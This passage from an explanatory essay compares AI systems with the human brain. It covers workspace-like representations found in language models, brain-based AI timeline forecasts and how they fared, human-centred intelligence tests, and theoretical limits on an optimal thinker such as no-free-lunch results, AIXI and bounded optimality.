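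They also restored some of the resemblance by training networks to name objects while relying on the parts of each picture that people had highlighted. These networks better predicted the activity of the monkey's neurons. So artificial networks can work more like a brain, but higher accuracy alone doesn't make them do so.

### A workspace in a language model

The best recent evidence for convergence comes from language models. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, most of the brain's work happens automatically in specialised circuits. A few items at a time enter a shared workspace, which makes them available to many circuits at once. People can report these items, hold them in mind and reason with them. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, attribute the workspace to neurons whose long axons connect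 distant parts of the cortex.

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, reported something similar in their own models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began by looking for internal activity that a model could put into words. They calculated how a tiny change to a token's list of numbers at one layer would alter the final lists, from which the model produces its output, at that token and all later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand texts:

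J = average of (change in final list ÷ change in this layer's list)

J is a grid of numbers that shows how changes at one layer affect the output, averaged across texts to remove effects that occur in only one of them. From J, the researchers could work out, for each word in the model's vocabulary, a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later.

They then tested whether these patterns behave like the contents of a workspace. In one prompt, they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in Claude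 Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

One pattern could also affect the answers to many kinds of question, as the theory predicts. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But only 76 of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers gave the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

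Routine processing hardly depended on the patterns. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at each token across many layers. The model could still classify sentences and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero.

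The brain's workspace also has a threshold. A faint picture either sets off widespread activity or soon fades, with little in between. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar threshold in a model by blending the inputs for two country names in different proportions. Activity in the model's early layers reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through, it switched sharply to one country or the other.

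### How close the match is

The commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) suggests that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thinking. Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the workspace theory's success because they developed it, but they also list important differences between the model and the brain. The brain keeps an item active by sending signals round in loops, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Their theory predicts specialised neurons for the workspace, but in the model the same units carry workspace patterns and everything else. The model also seems to hold more at once. About 25 word patterns are active at a time, which they think amount to about six distinct ideas, while human working memory holds three or four items.

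Anthropic also published other experts' views in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness found strong evidence that some of the model's representations are available for both report and reasoning. They were less sure that these form a unified workspace. The method selects patterns for their influence on later words, so the patterns' wide influence is unsurprising. Gurnee and colleagues also did not show that the model has the separate specialised modules that, in the original theory, a workspace connects.

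Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company, and got similar results. He took no strong view on the comparison with the brain, but gave a plausible reason why such patterns would develop. If many circuits produce the idea of basketball and many others use it, a shared format saves each pair of circuits from needing its own. That reason applies to brains as much as to transformers, so it supports the view that systems facing this problem tend towards the same solution.

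### Inherited from human text

Another explanation for the likeness is that language models learn from text written by people. If human brains have a workspace, human writing consists mostly of what passed through it, because people can write down only thoughts they can report. A model might predict such writing best by imitating the process that produced it. The model's workspace would then be a copy of the human one, and the likeness would not show that a system that learned nothing from people would develop a workspace too.

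Training text can't explain everything, because it doesn't describe how a transformer's layers should be arranged. Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace in a model that had only learned to predict text, so Anthropic's later training of the model as an assistant didn't cause it. But a model could inherit human habits of thought while learning to predict human text.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest instead that the workspace they found consists of words because words are nearly all the model takes in and all it can produce. They predict that a language model able to generate images could develop a visual part of its workspace. Confirming this would show that a system's inputs and outputs shape its workspace, but it wouldn't rule out inheritance from people, who also make most of the pictures such models learn from.

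The evidence from vision has a milder form of the same problem. People chose what to photograph, put the object near the middle and decided what to call it. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis relies on data that people shaped twice, by taking the pictures and by writing the captions. Engineers also borrow architectures from one another, so a hundred networks represent far fewer than a hundred independent attempts.

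Networks that learn without human data make a cleaner test, because they can't have picked up a brain-like arrangement from text or photographs. In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained networks to keep track of their position while moving through a simulated space. Some units came to respond at regularly spaced locations, much as "grid cells" do in a part of the rodent brain involved in navigation. Feather and colleagues report that the best models of this brain area predict its activity nearly as well as another animal's brain does. But in 2022 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that most networks trained to track their position learned to do it without developing grid-like units. The units appeared reliably only when researchers made particular choices about how the network had to represent its position, so training a network to track its position was not enough by itself to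 produce them.

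## Have forecasts and tests based on the human brain misled?

People can measure machines against the brain even when the machines work quite differently from it. Forecasters have used the brain's computing power to predict when AI will match people, and researchers have used human performance to judge whether AI can think. Forecasters may go wrong by assuming that a machine needs as much computation as a brain, and researchers by treating the human way of solving a problem as the only real one.

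### Four estimates of the brain's computing power

In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10^13 calculations per second to match a human brain, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but nobody had software that could make it think.

Joseph Carlsmith's later estimate was more cautious. He looked for a computing speed that would be enough, with the right software, to do everything the brain does. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), he compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a similar bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

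His main method was to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's signals. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. One FLOP might be enough to model each event's effect on the next cell, but he allowed up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought modeling learning would probably fit within this range, and that slower signals, such as chemicals that spread widely, would add little.

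The next method starts from a part of the brain whose job a program can already do. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP per second to keep up. Carlsmith guessed that fully matching human recognition would take 100 times as much, and that this job occupies between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain. On those guesses, the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. He called the guesses "very made-up", and other plausible ones gave results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Scaling up from the retina gave an even wider range, from 10^12 to 10^20.

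He also used the Landauer limit to look for a maximum. The brain's 20 watts would allow about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second if each one erased a single bit, or about 10^19 with today's multiplication circuits, which erase many more. A computation can in principle erase very few bits, so neither figure is a strict maximum. Finally, he looked briefly at how fast the brain moves information. Comparing it with a graphics chip suggested 10^14 FLOP per second or less, and comparing it with supercomputers suggested 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

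Carlsmith's best guess of about 10^15 relies mostly on the first method. He thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. He also warned that the way he found experts may have favoured those who leaned towards low figures. If his best guess is right, ten graphics chips costing about $10,000 each could have done enough arithmetic in 2020, but they might not have had enough memory, and nobody knew how to train a suitable program to run on them.

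### From computing power to a date

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to account for training too. She wanted to know when AI might become "transformative", meaning that it changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, known as biological anchors, first estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then estimates when someone could afford it.

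For the first step, Cotra used six comparisons with biology. In a 2022 guide to her report, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives these middle estimates and the weight she put on each comparison.

| Anchor | Training computation, FLOP | Weight, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10^28 | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30 |
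| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10 |

She kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that all six were much too low.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the brain's training. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would do 10^24 FLOP in that time. Cotra's estimate is 10,000 times higher, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A lower figure would also have implied that AI systems that already existed had a good chance of being transformative.

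The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by all animals with neurons since the first ones appeared. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm with about 300 neurons. At a few thousand FLOP per second each, that comes to about 10^41 FLOP over some 600 million years.

Most of the forecast's probability went to the three neural network anchors. These assume that the machine computes about as fast as a brain and has as many weights as a network of that speed usually has. They differ in their horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. A wrong word shows up at once, but a bad business plan may take months to fail. If a network uses 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience and needs 3 × 10^14 lessons of 30 seconds each,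 training takes about 10^32 FLOP, the short-horizon figure. Lessons of several hours would take about a thousand times more computation. The genome anchor also uses a long horizon, but assumes the network has only as many weights as the human genome has bytes.

For the second step, Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the required computation every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training runs to grow quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's economy. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), this gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra said the estimates were still "very much in flux" and asked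 people not to share the main charts widely.

### Twenty watts and a bird's engine

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that thinking machines will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy differently from brains, so the brain's power use doesn't help predict the date. He thought the same was true of computation. He also expected researchers to find better methods long before they could afford Cotra's larger training runs, so he thought her forecast of 2050 was too late.

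Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* uses it to set limits on when AI will arrive. If training a very large network by known methods would work, AI should arrive roughly by the time someone can afford that training, and a better method would bring it sooner. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky as long as people don't treat the middle of the range as a prediction. The answer also depends on known methods being good enough, which measuring the brain can't show.

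Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defended the comparison by analogy with flight. Engineers never matched the complexity or efficiency of a bird's wing, but they built working aeroplanes soon after engines became powerful enough for their weight. A bird's muscles would have been a useful guide to how much power they needed. Similarly, the size of a brain and the length of its training might indicate roughly when simple, wasteful AI designs would begin to work, even if nobody understood the brain. Kokotajlo called this weak evidence. The argument depends on scale being as important to thinking as engine power is to flight.

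In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo called Cotra's framework the best thing anyone had written on the subject, but he thought her estimates of the computation needed were much too high. He later recalled that putting his own numbers into her spreadsheet had given a date of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people choose a date first and then find numbers that produce it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his mind about the date.

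### What happened after 2020

By autumn 2026 no AI had changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so nobody can yet say which anchor was right. But several of the numbers can be checked.

Google's PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than twice the 10^24 that a human brain performs in a lifetime. By a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, or 500 lifetimes. Anyone who expected a machine to learn as much as a person from the same amount of computation would have predicted transformative AI too early. Cotra avoided this mistake by multiplying the lifetime figure by 10,000.

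Cotra's own forecast now looks too late, mainly because she underestimated how fast training methods would improve. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reports John Crox's comparison of the forecast with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had expected effective computation, which counts both more computing and better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the expected rate gives a 600-fold increase and the actual rate a 140,000-fold increase.

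Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were fairly close, although she left out the trend towards longer training runs. Her largest error was in the efficiency of training methods, which improved by a factor of about 3 a year instead of the 1.3 she forecast. That error accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference between the forecast and actual overall growth rates, on a logarithmic scale.

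She had based this number mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 researchers needed 44 times less computation to match the accuracy of a well-known network from 2012, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't test their methods on it directly. Even the study's rate, about 1.7 times a year, would have been too slow. Alexander explains that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Cotra had said she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model, and a blogger called nostalgebraist had singled it out as a weakness.

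An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would have mattered less. An estimate ten times too high would delay the predicted date by about two years at Cotra's growth rate and about one year at the actual rate. Carlsmith's full range, from 10^13 to 10^17, covers about seven years at Cotra's rate and four at the actual rate. The choice of anchor matters more, since the evolution anchor is 10^13 times larger than the lifetime anchor. But Alexander reports that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor based on the human brain, with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the result.

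When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, the predicted date moved to 2030. A rough calculation with Cotra's anchors gives similar dates. If methods improved threefold each year from 2020 to 2025, training Grok 4 was equivalent to using about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is already above the lifetime anchor. If that figure grew 10.7-fold each year, training runs would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2028 and the medium-horizon one around the end of 2030. Growth may slow before then, and although these dates agree with other people's current forecasts, they haven't yet been confirmed.

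The horizon is still the most uncertain part of the brain comparison. Alexander argues that the shortest horizon is already ruled out, because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds but has not become transformative. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, put one model at 16 hours or more in May 2026. But Cotra's horizon was the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training, not the length of task a trained model can do. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, which gives immediate feedback, yet they can finish jobs that take people hours. This suggests that learning to do long tasks may not always require equally long training horizons, which would favour the lower anchors.

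Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late. But the new kind of AI he expected has not appeared, and most of the progress since 2020 has come from the larger training runs and steadily better methods that Cotra built her forecast on. Her error in estimating how fast methods would improve does support his objection, though. If the computation needed to train a given system can fall threefold in a year while the brain stays the same, the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much a machine will need.

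### Failing for the wrong reason

Tests of AI can also mislead when testers assume that a machine is like a person. In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two such errors. One is to conclude that a system lacks an ability when it failed for an incidental reason. The other is to dismiss a success because the system used a method that people don't.

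A study comparing how people and language models handle nested sentences is an example of the first error. In "the dogs that the girl near the trees feeds are hungry", the verb "feeds" must agree with "girl", although "trees" is closer. The study found that people did better than the models. Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind pointed out that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions and practice. When he gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had.

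Testers shouldn't explain away every failure this way, or no test could show that a machine lacks an ability. They need to remove the suspected obstacle, keep everything else the same, and see whether the machine succeeds. They also have to check that they haven't given it the answer. A few examples in a prompt are fair if people had more practice than that, but not if one of the examples contains the solution.

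### Succeeding in a strange way

A small transformer that Neel Nanda and his colleagues studied in 2023 illustrates why the second error is wrong. They had trained it to add whole numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping back to 0 after 112, as hours wrap around on a clock. Its training included about 30 per cent of the possible sums, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. They found that it represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining sines and cosines. Children don't learn to add this way, but the method works on new sums, so it would be odd to deny that the network can add.

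The method does matter when it would fail in other situations. Recognising ducks by the water behind them is a bad method because it fails on dry land, not because monkeys recognise ducks differently. A tester can look for such failures without deciding how a thinking system ought to work.

### Chollet's human-centred measure

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a useful test should be centred on people. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills across a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differed from the old ones. By this definition, a chess program that has become highly skilled by playing millions of games may have little intelligence, while a child who learns an unfamiliar game in ten minutes shows more.

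Any such test has to cover some range of tasks, and Chollet argued that no system can do well on every possible task. He chose tasks that people can do because human abilities are the only broad range we understand well enough to test, and the one most relevant to us. (Others have proposed formal measures without a human standard.) To let people and machines start with the same knowledge, he based his puzzles only on ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and the idea that some things act with a goal.

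This doesn't commit Chollet to either of the errors that Millière and Rathkopf describe, because he uses people to choose the tasks and judge their difficulty but lets a machine solve the puzzles by any method. However, the test reveals little about abilities people lack. For example, a machine that quickly learned to understand bat calls would get no credit for it. A low score can also come from an obstacle unrelated to learning, such as difficulty reading a coloured grid that the tester has turned into a long row of digits.

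The results for ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, show how much test conditions can affect scores. The test consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all of the games, while the best AI models at the time scored about 0.5 per cent. In September ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the new model scored 62.7 per cent with the same standard software as its rivals. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps available.

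The March scores didn't prove that language models couldn't learn unfamiliar games, since the models were learning them within six months. A test that is easy for people and hard for machines identifies a real weakness, but it is a poor guide to how long that weakness will last.

The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent is harder to interpret. If the standard software merely made it hard for the model to keep track of its earlier moves, the lower score understates how well the model can learn. But remembering what happened a few minutes ago is part of learning a game, and people have to do it without special software. The higher score fairly measures the model and OpenAI's software together. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models, for which it is better suited, and doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence.

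Neither score shows how much practice the model had on similar games before the test. Applying Chollet's definition requires that information, because a system that needed a million practice games has learned much less efficiently than a person who needed none. The games in the test were new to the model, but developers knew what kind of games to expect and could have trained it on thousands of similar ones.

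## Can any single design be the best at thinking?

Chollet built his test around human abilities because he thought no system could do well on every possible task. If he is right, there may be no best possible thinker, whether a brain or anything else. Computer scientists have studied this question mathematically, and the answer depends on which problems a system will face and which machine it runs on.

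### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and others proved several versions of the no-free-lunch theorem. They showed that no learning method does better than any other, or better than random guessing, when performance is averaged over all possible problems of a given kind and every problem counts equally.

The smallest case has two points, A and B, each labelled 0 or 1. A learner sees the label of A and has to guess the label of B. One learner, Same, guesses that the labels match, and another, Opposite, guesses that they differ.

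| Label of A | Label of B | Same | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Both learners are right in two cases out of four, and no other learner can do better or worse. Whether A is 0 or 1, two cases remain, one with B as 0 and one with B as 1, so either guess is right in exactly one of them. A learner that tosses a coin is also right half the time on average.

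*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version of the no free lunch theorem for any number of points and labels. Averaged over all possible labellings with ten labels, every learner mislabels 90 per cent of the points it hasn't seen, however many it has seen.

### Why some learners do better in our world

The proof works only if all four cases are equally common. If the two cases with matching labels each occur 40 per cent of the time and the other two each occur 10 per cent, Same is right 80 per cent of the time and Opposite only 20 per cent. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of someone who has seen a blue sky every day for a thousand years. If every sequence of colours were equally likely, that person would have no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow.

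Most of the problems in the theorem's average have no pattern to learn. Fewer than 1 in 500 strings of 0s and 1s of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. Predicting a typical string is therefore like predicting coin tosses, and it hardly matters that all learners are equally bad at it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) concludes that the theorem's practical importance depends on which problems are common in the real world and how well they suit a learner's biases.

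Some cases can be more common than others without giving any learner an advantage. If the two cases in which A is 0 each occurred 40 per cent of the time, knowing A would still not help to predict B, and every learner would be right half the time. Even when there is a pattern to find, a learner needs suitable examples. Lattimore and Hutter imagine labelling the sixteen four-digit strings of 0s and 1s by their first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably label every string 0 and get the other eight wrong. With a random sample, it would probably find the rule.

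The theorem came up again in December 2025, when Yann LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, disagreed. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general" and argued that, in theory, a system with such an architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Even if he is right about brains, that wouldn't make them the best design, because a very slow and wasteful computer could also learn anything computable under those conditions.

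### A score for every possible agent

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and proposed a way to score any system across all the environments a computer could simulate. At each step, an agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show (the action), sees the coins (the observation) and wins a dollar if it is right (the reward).

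The score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

- π is the agent, which may be a program, an animal or a person.
- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent would get in that environment on average.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, the reference machine.
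- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that all the weighted rewards are added together, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.1 in the other would score about 0.116. An agent that earned 0.4 and 1.0 would score about 0.081, although its unweighted average is higher. Legg and Hutter point out that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.

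The weights are a form of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Legg and Hutter consider it intelligent to prefer the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their effort to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because nobody has shown that real environments become rarer in proportion to 2^(−K).

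Legg and Hutter also deliberately left efficiency out of the score. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. An agent could earn a high score by looking up its actions in an impossibly large table, so the highest-scoring agent might be a very inefficient basis for thinking. Because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, Legg and Hutter also wondered whether people would score very highly compared with some learning programs, but they had no experiments to settle the question.

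### AIXI

In 2000, Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that maximises this score. Before each action, AIXI weights every environment in the set, favouring those that are simple and fit what has happened so far. It then calculates the average reward for each possible course of action and takes the first step of the one with the highest average. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule AIXI out, because the score doesn't weight all environments equally.

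No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. A computer could look for the shortest description by trying programs in order of length, but some programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. A short program that is still running might eventually produce the right output, so the search may never be able to rule it out.

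Looking ahead would also take far too long, because even two possible actions and two possible observations at each step give about 10^60 possible sequences over 100 steps. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that computers can only approach the score gradually, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

AIXI could still be a useful standard even though nobody can build it, but only if the theory identifies one ideal agent. Researchers might then compare brains with that agent, as engineers compare real engines with an ideal engine that has no friction.

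### The choice of reference machine

The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine, just as a program may be short in one computer language and long in another. The difference is limited, because one machine can run another's programs using a fixed translator. A 100-bit translator adds at most 100 bits to any description. So when the task is only to predict a sequence that follows a computable rule, a bad choice of machine adds a limited number of errors.

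*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an agent that has to act has no such protection. For any routine that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing, there is a reference machine that gives a very short description to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent keeps to the routine, but a single departure sends the agent to "hell", the paper's term for a state in which it never gets another reward.

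If we set the adjustable number in the construction at 0.01, AIXI gives this environment a probability of about 99 per cent. Departing from the routine can then bring an expected reward of at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI keeps to the routine as long as it expects more than that from it. It can't discover that the threat is imaginary, because everything looks the same until it breaks the routine. In a bad enough routine, AIXI could predict only one bit in three correctly, while tossing a coin would get half right.

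An AIXI agent built with one reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible when it is measured with another. Any routine a computer can follow, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible if the reference machine is chosen to suit it.

Hutter had proved that AIXI is on the Pareto frontier if each environment counts as a separate measure. This doesn't support the theory, because Leike and Hutter later showed that every agent is on that frontier. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice for ever and gives the other nothing.

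Legg and Hutter expected switching between simple reference machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. The machines described above may be contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine doesn't solve this problem because, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, someone still has to choose the standard. The requirement might not exclude the bad machines either, since the one in the example above needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

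Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter describe an agent, designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance approaches the best available in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. To do this, it has to try actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It may also fall into a trap, after which even the best available performance is very poor. An animal that explored like this would probably not live long enough to benefit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still holds that the choice of weights can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, so the theory has not singled out one best agent.

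### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed a more practical standard. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in the same environments. In symbols, a bounded-optimal program l maximises V(l, M, E), where M is the machine, E is the set of environments with their probabilities, and V is the average value of the results. The time a program spends thinking affects its results because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

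In Russell and Subramanian's chess example, a program could in principle find the perfect move by examining every possible continuation, but this might take 10^50 times too long, so the program would lose on time. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, so at least one of them must have the best average results under tournament rules. Nobody knows which program that is, but unlike AIXI, it could run on a real machine.

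The best program changes with the deadline. Suppose a machine can use a procedure that takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, one that takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, or one that takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. The first is best if the deadline is 3 seconds away, the second if it is 6, and the third if it is 8. If the deadline is unpredictable, it may be best to get a rough answer quickly and then try to improve it. In a simulation of a machine that reads postcodes on letters, Russell and Subramanian found that running several networks in turn, with no extra computing power, did about 7 per cent better than the best single network when six letters arrived per minute on average.

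The energy used by memory and communication can also change which program is best. For example, two programs could give equally good answers in different ways. Lookup stores its answers, and retrieving one takes a single fetch from memory and 10 arithmetic operations. Calculator works out each answer from scratch, which takes 1,000 operations and no fetches. If an operation uses one unit of energy, Lookup uses less energy than Calculator only when a fetch uses less than 990 units.

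| Energy per fetch | Lookup, per answer | Calculator, per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,010 | 1,000 |

Lookup is better when memory is nearby, and Calculator is better when it is distant, although both programs give the same answers to the same questions. A machine with no room for the stored answers can't run Lookup at all. Brains and chips differ in how far away their memory is, since it is close in a synapse and often distant on a chip.

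Some designs may still work well across many conditions. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs the best procedure for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on. On a machine four times as fast, this program does at least as well as one designed for the actual deadline does on the original machine. The first doubling of speed makes up for the time spent on earlier procedures, and the second for deadlines that fall between the steps. They speculate that good designs will stay much the same over a fairly wide range of machine speeds and sizes. But the proof only covers changes in the deadline, and moving from neurons to silicon also changes the resources that memory and communication need relative to arithmetic.

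### What the brain could be optimal for

Bounded optimality gives a clear meaning to the claim that the brain is optimal. The machine is a network of neurons in a body that has to grow, feed and cool it. The environments are those in which our ancestors lived, and the value of a result is its contribution to survival and reproduction. The brain is then optimal if no other arrangement of neurons in such a body would have done better in those environments.

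We can't use mathematics to determine whether the brain is bounded-optimal, meaning the best of all the arrangements that neurons allow. Evolution could reach only some of those arrangements by small, useful steps. To find out, we have to compare real brains with feasible alternatives, as experimenters have done for signals at a single synapse. Even if the whole brain were bounded-optimal, the same arrangement might not be the best for doing mathematics, or for a machine with copper wires and a mains supply.

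## How wide is the range of possible minds?

If the best way to think depends on the machine and the problems it faces, there may be many good designs for a mind, and people have met only a few of them. Philosophers and computer scientists often picture these designs as a space in which similar minds lie close together and different ones far apart. Some hold that human minds fill only a tiny part of this space. If so, a theory of intelligence based on people could leave out most possible minds.

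### The space of possible minds

The idea of a space of possible minds comes from Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, who published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* in 1984. According to Ball (2022), who quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman expected this space to have many gaps and many extremes, with devices as simple as thermostats at one extreme. He wanted to give up the search for a single boundary between things with minds and things without, and he also rejected a smooth scale from simple minds to clever ones.

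Sloman wanted researchers to list what different systems can do, such as recognising a face or solving a problem, and work out which mechanisms make each ability possible. He later added a space of requirements, because a design that meets one set of needs may not meet another. Bounded optimality is similar, since a program counts as optimal only for a given machine and set of environments. This project doesn't depend on how large the space of minds is.

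In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a map of possible minds on which one tiny circle contains all humans and another, only a little larger, contains all life on Earth (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2014, *The Universe of Minds*). Other possible minds fill the rest of the map. The whole map lies inside a still larger space of processes that produce good designs, whether or not they think. Yudkowsky placed evolution in this larger space and thought AIXI might belong there too.

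We have good evidence that people resemble one another. A child's brain develops from a mixture of two parents' genes, which have to work together, so human brains can't differ very much in their basic design. According to a page on the AI Alignment Forum, almost any human has the same basic emotions and senses and speaks a language. These traits come from adaptation to the same ancestral environment, so we have no reason to expect them in a random alien or AI. But we can't infer from the likeness between people how many other minds are possible or how much they differ from ours.

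### What counting minds can prove

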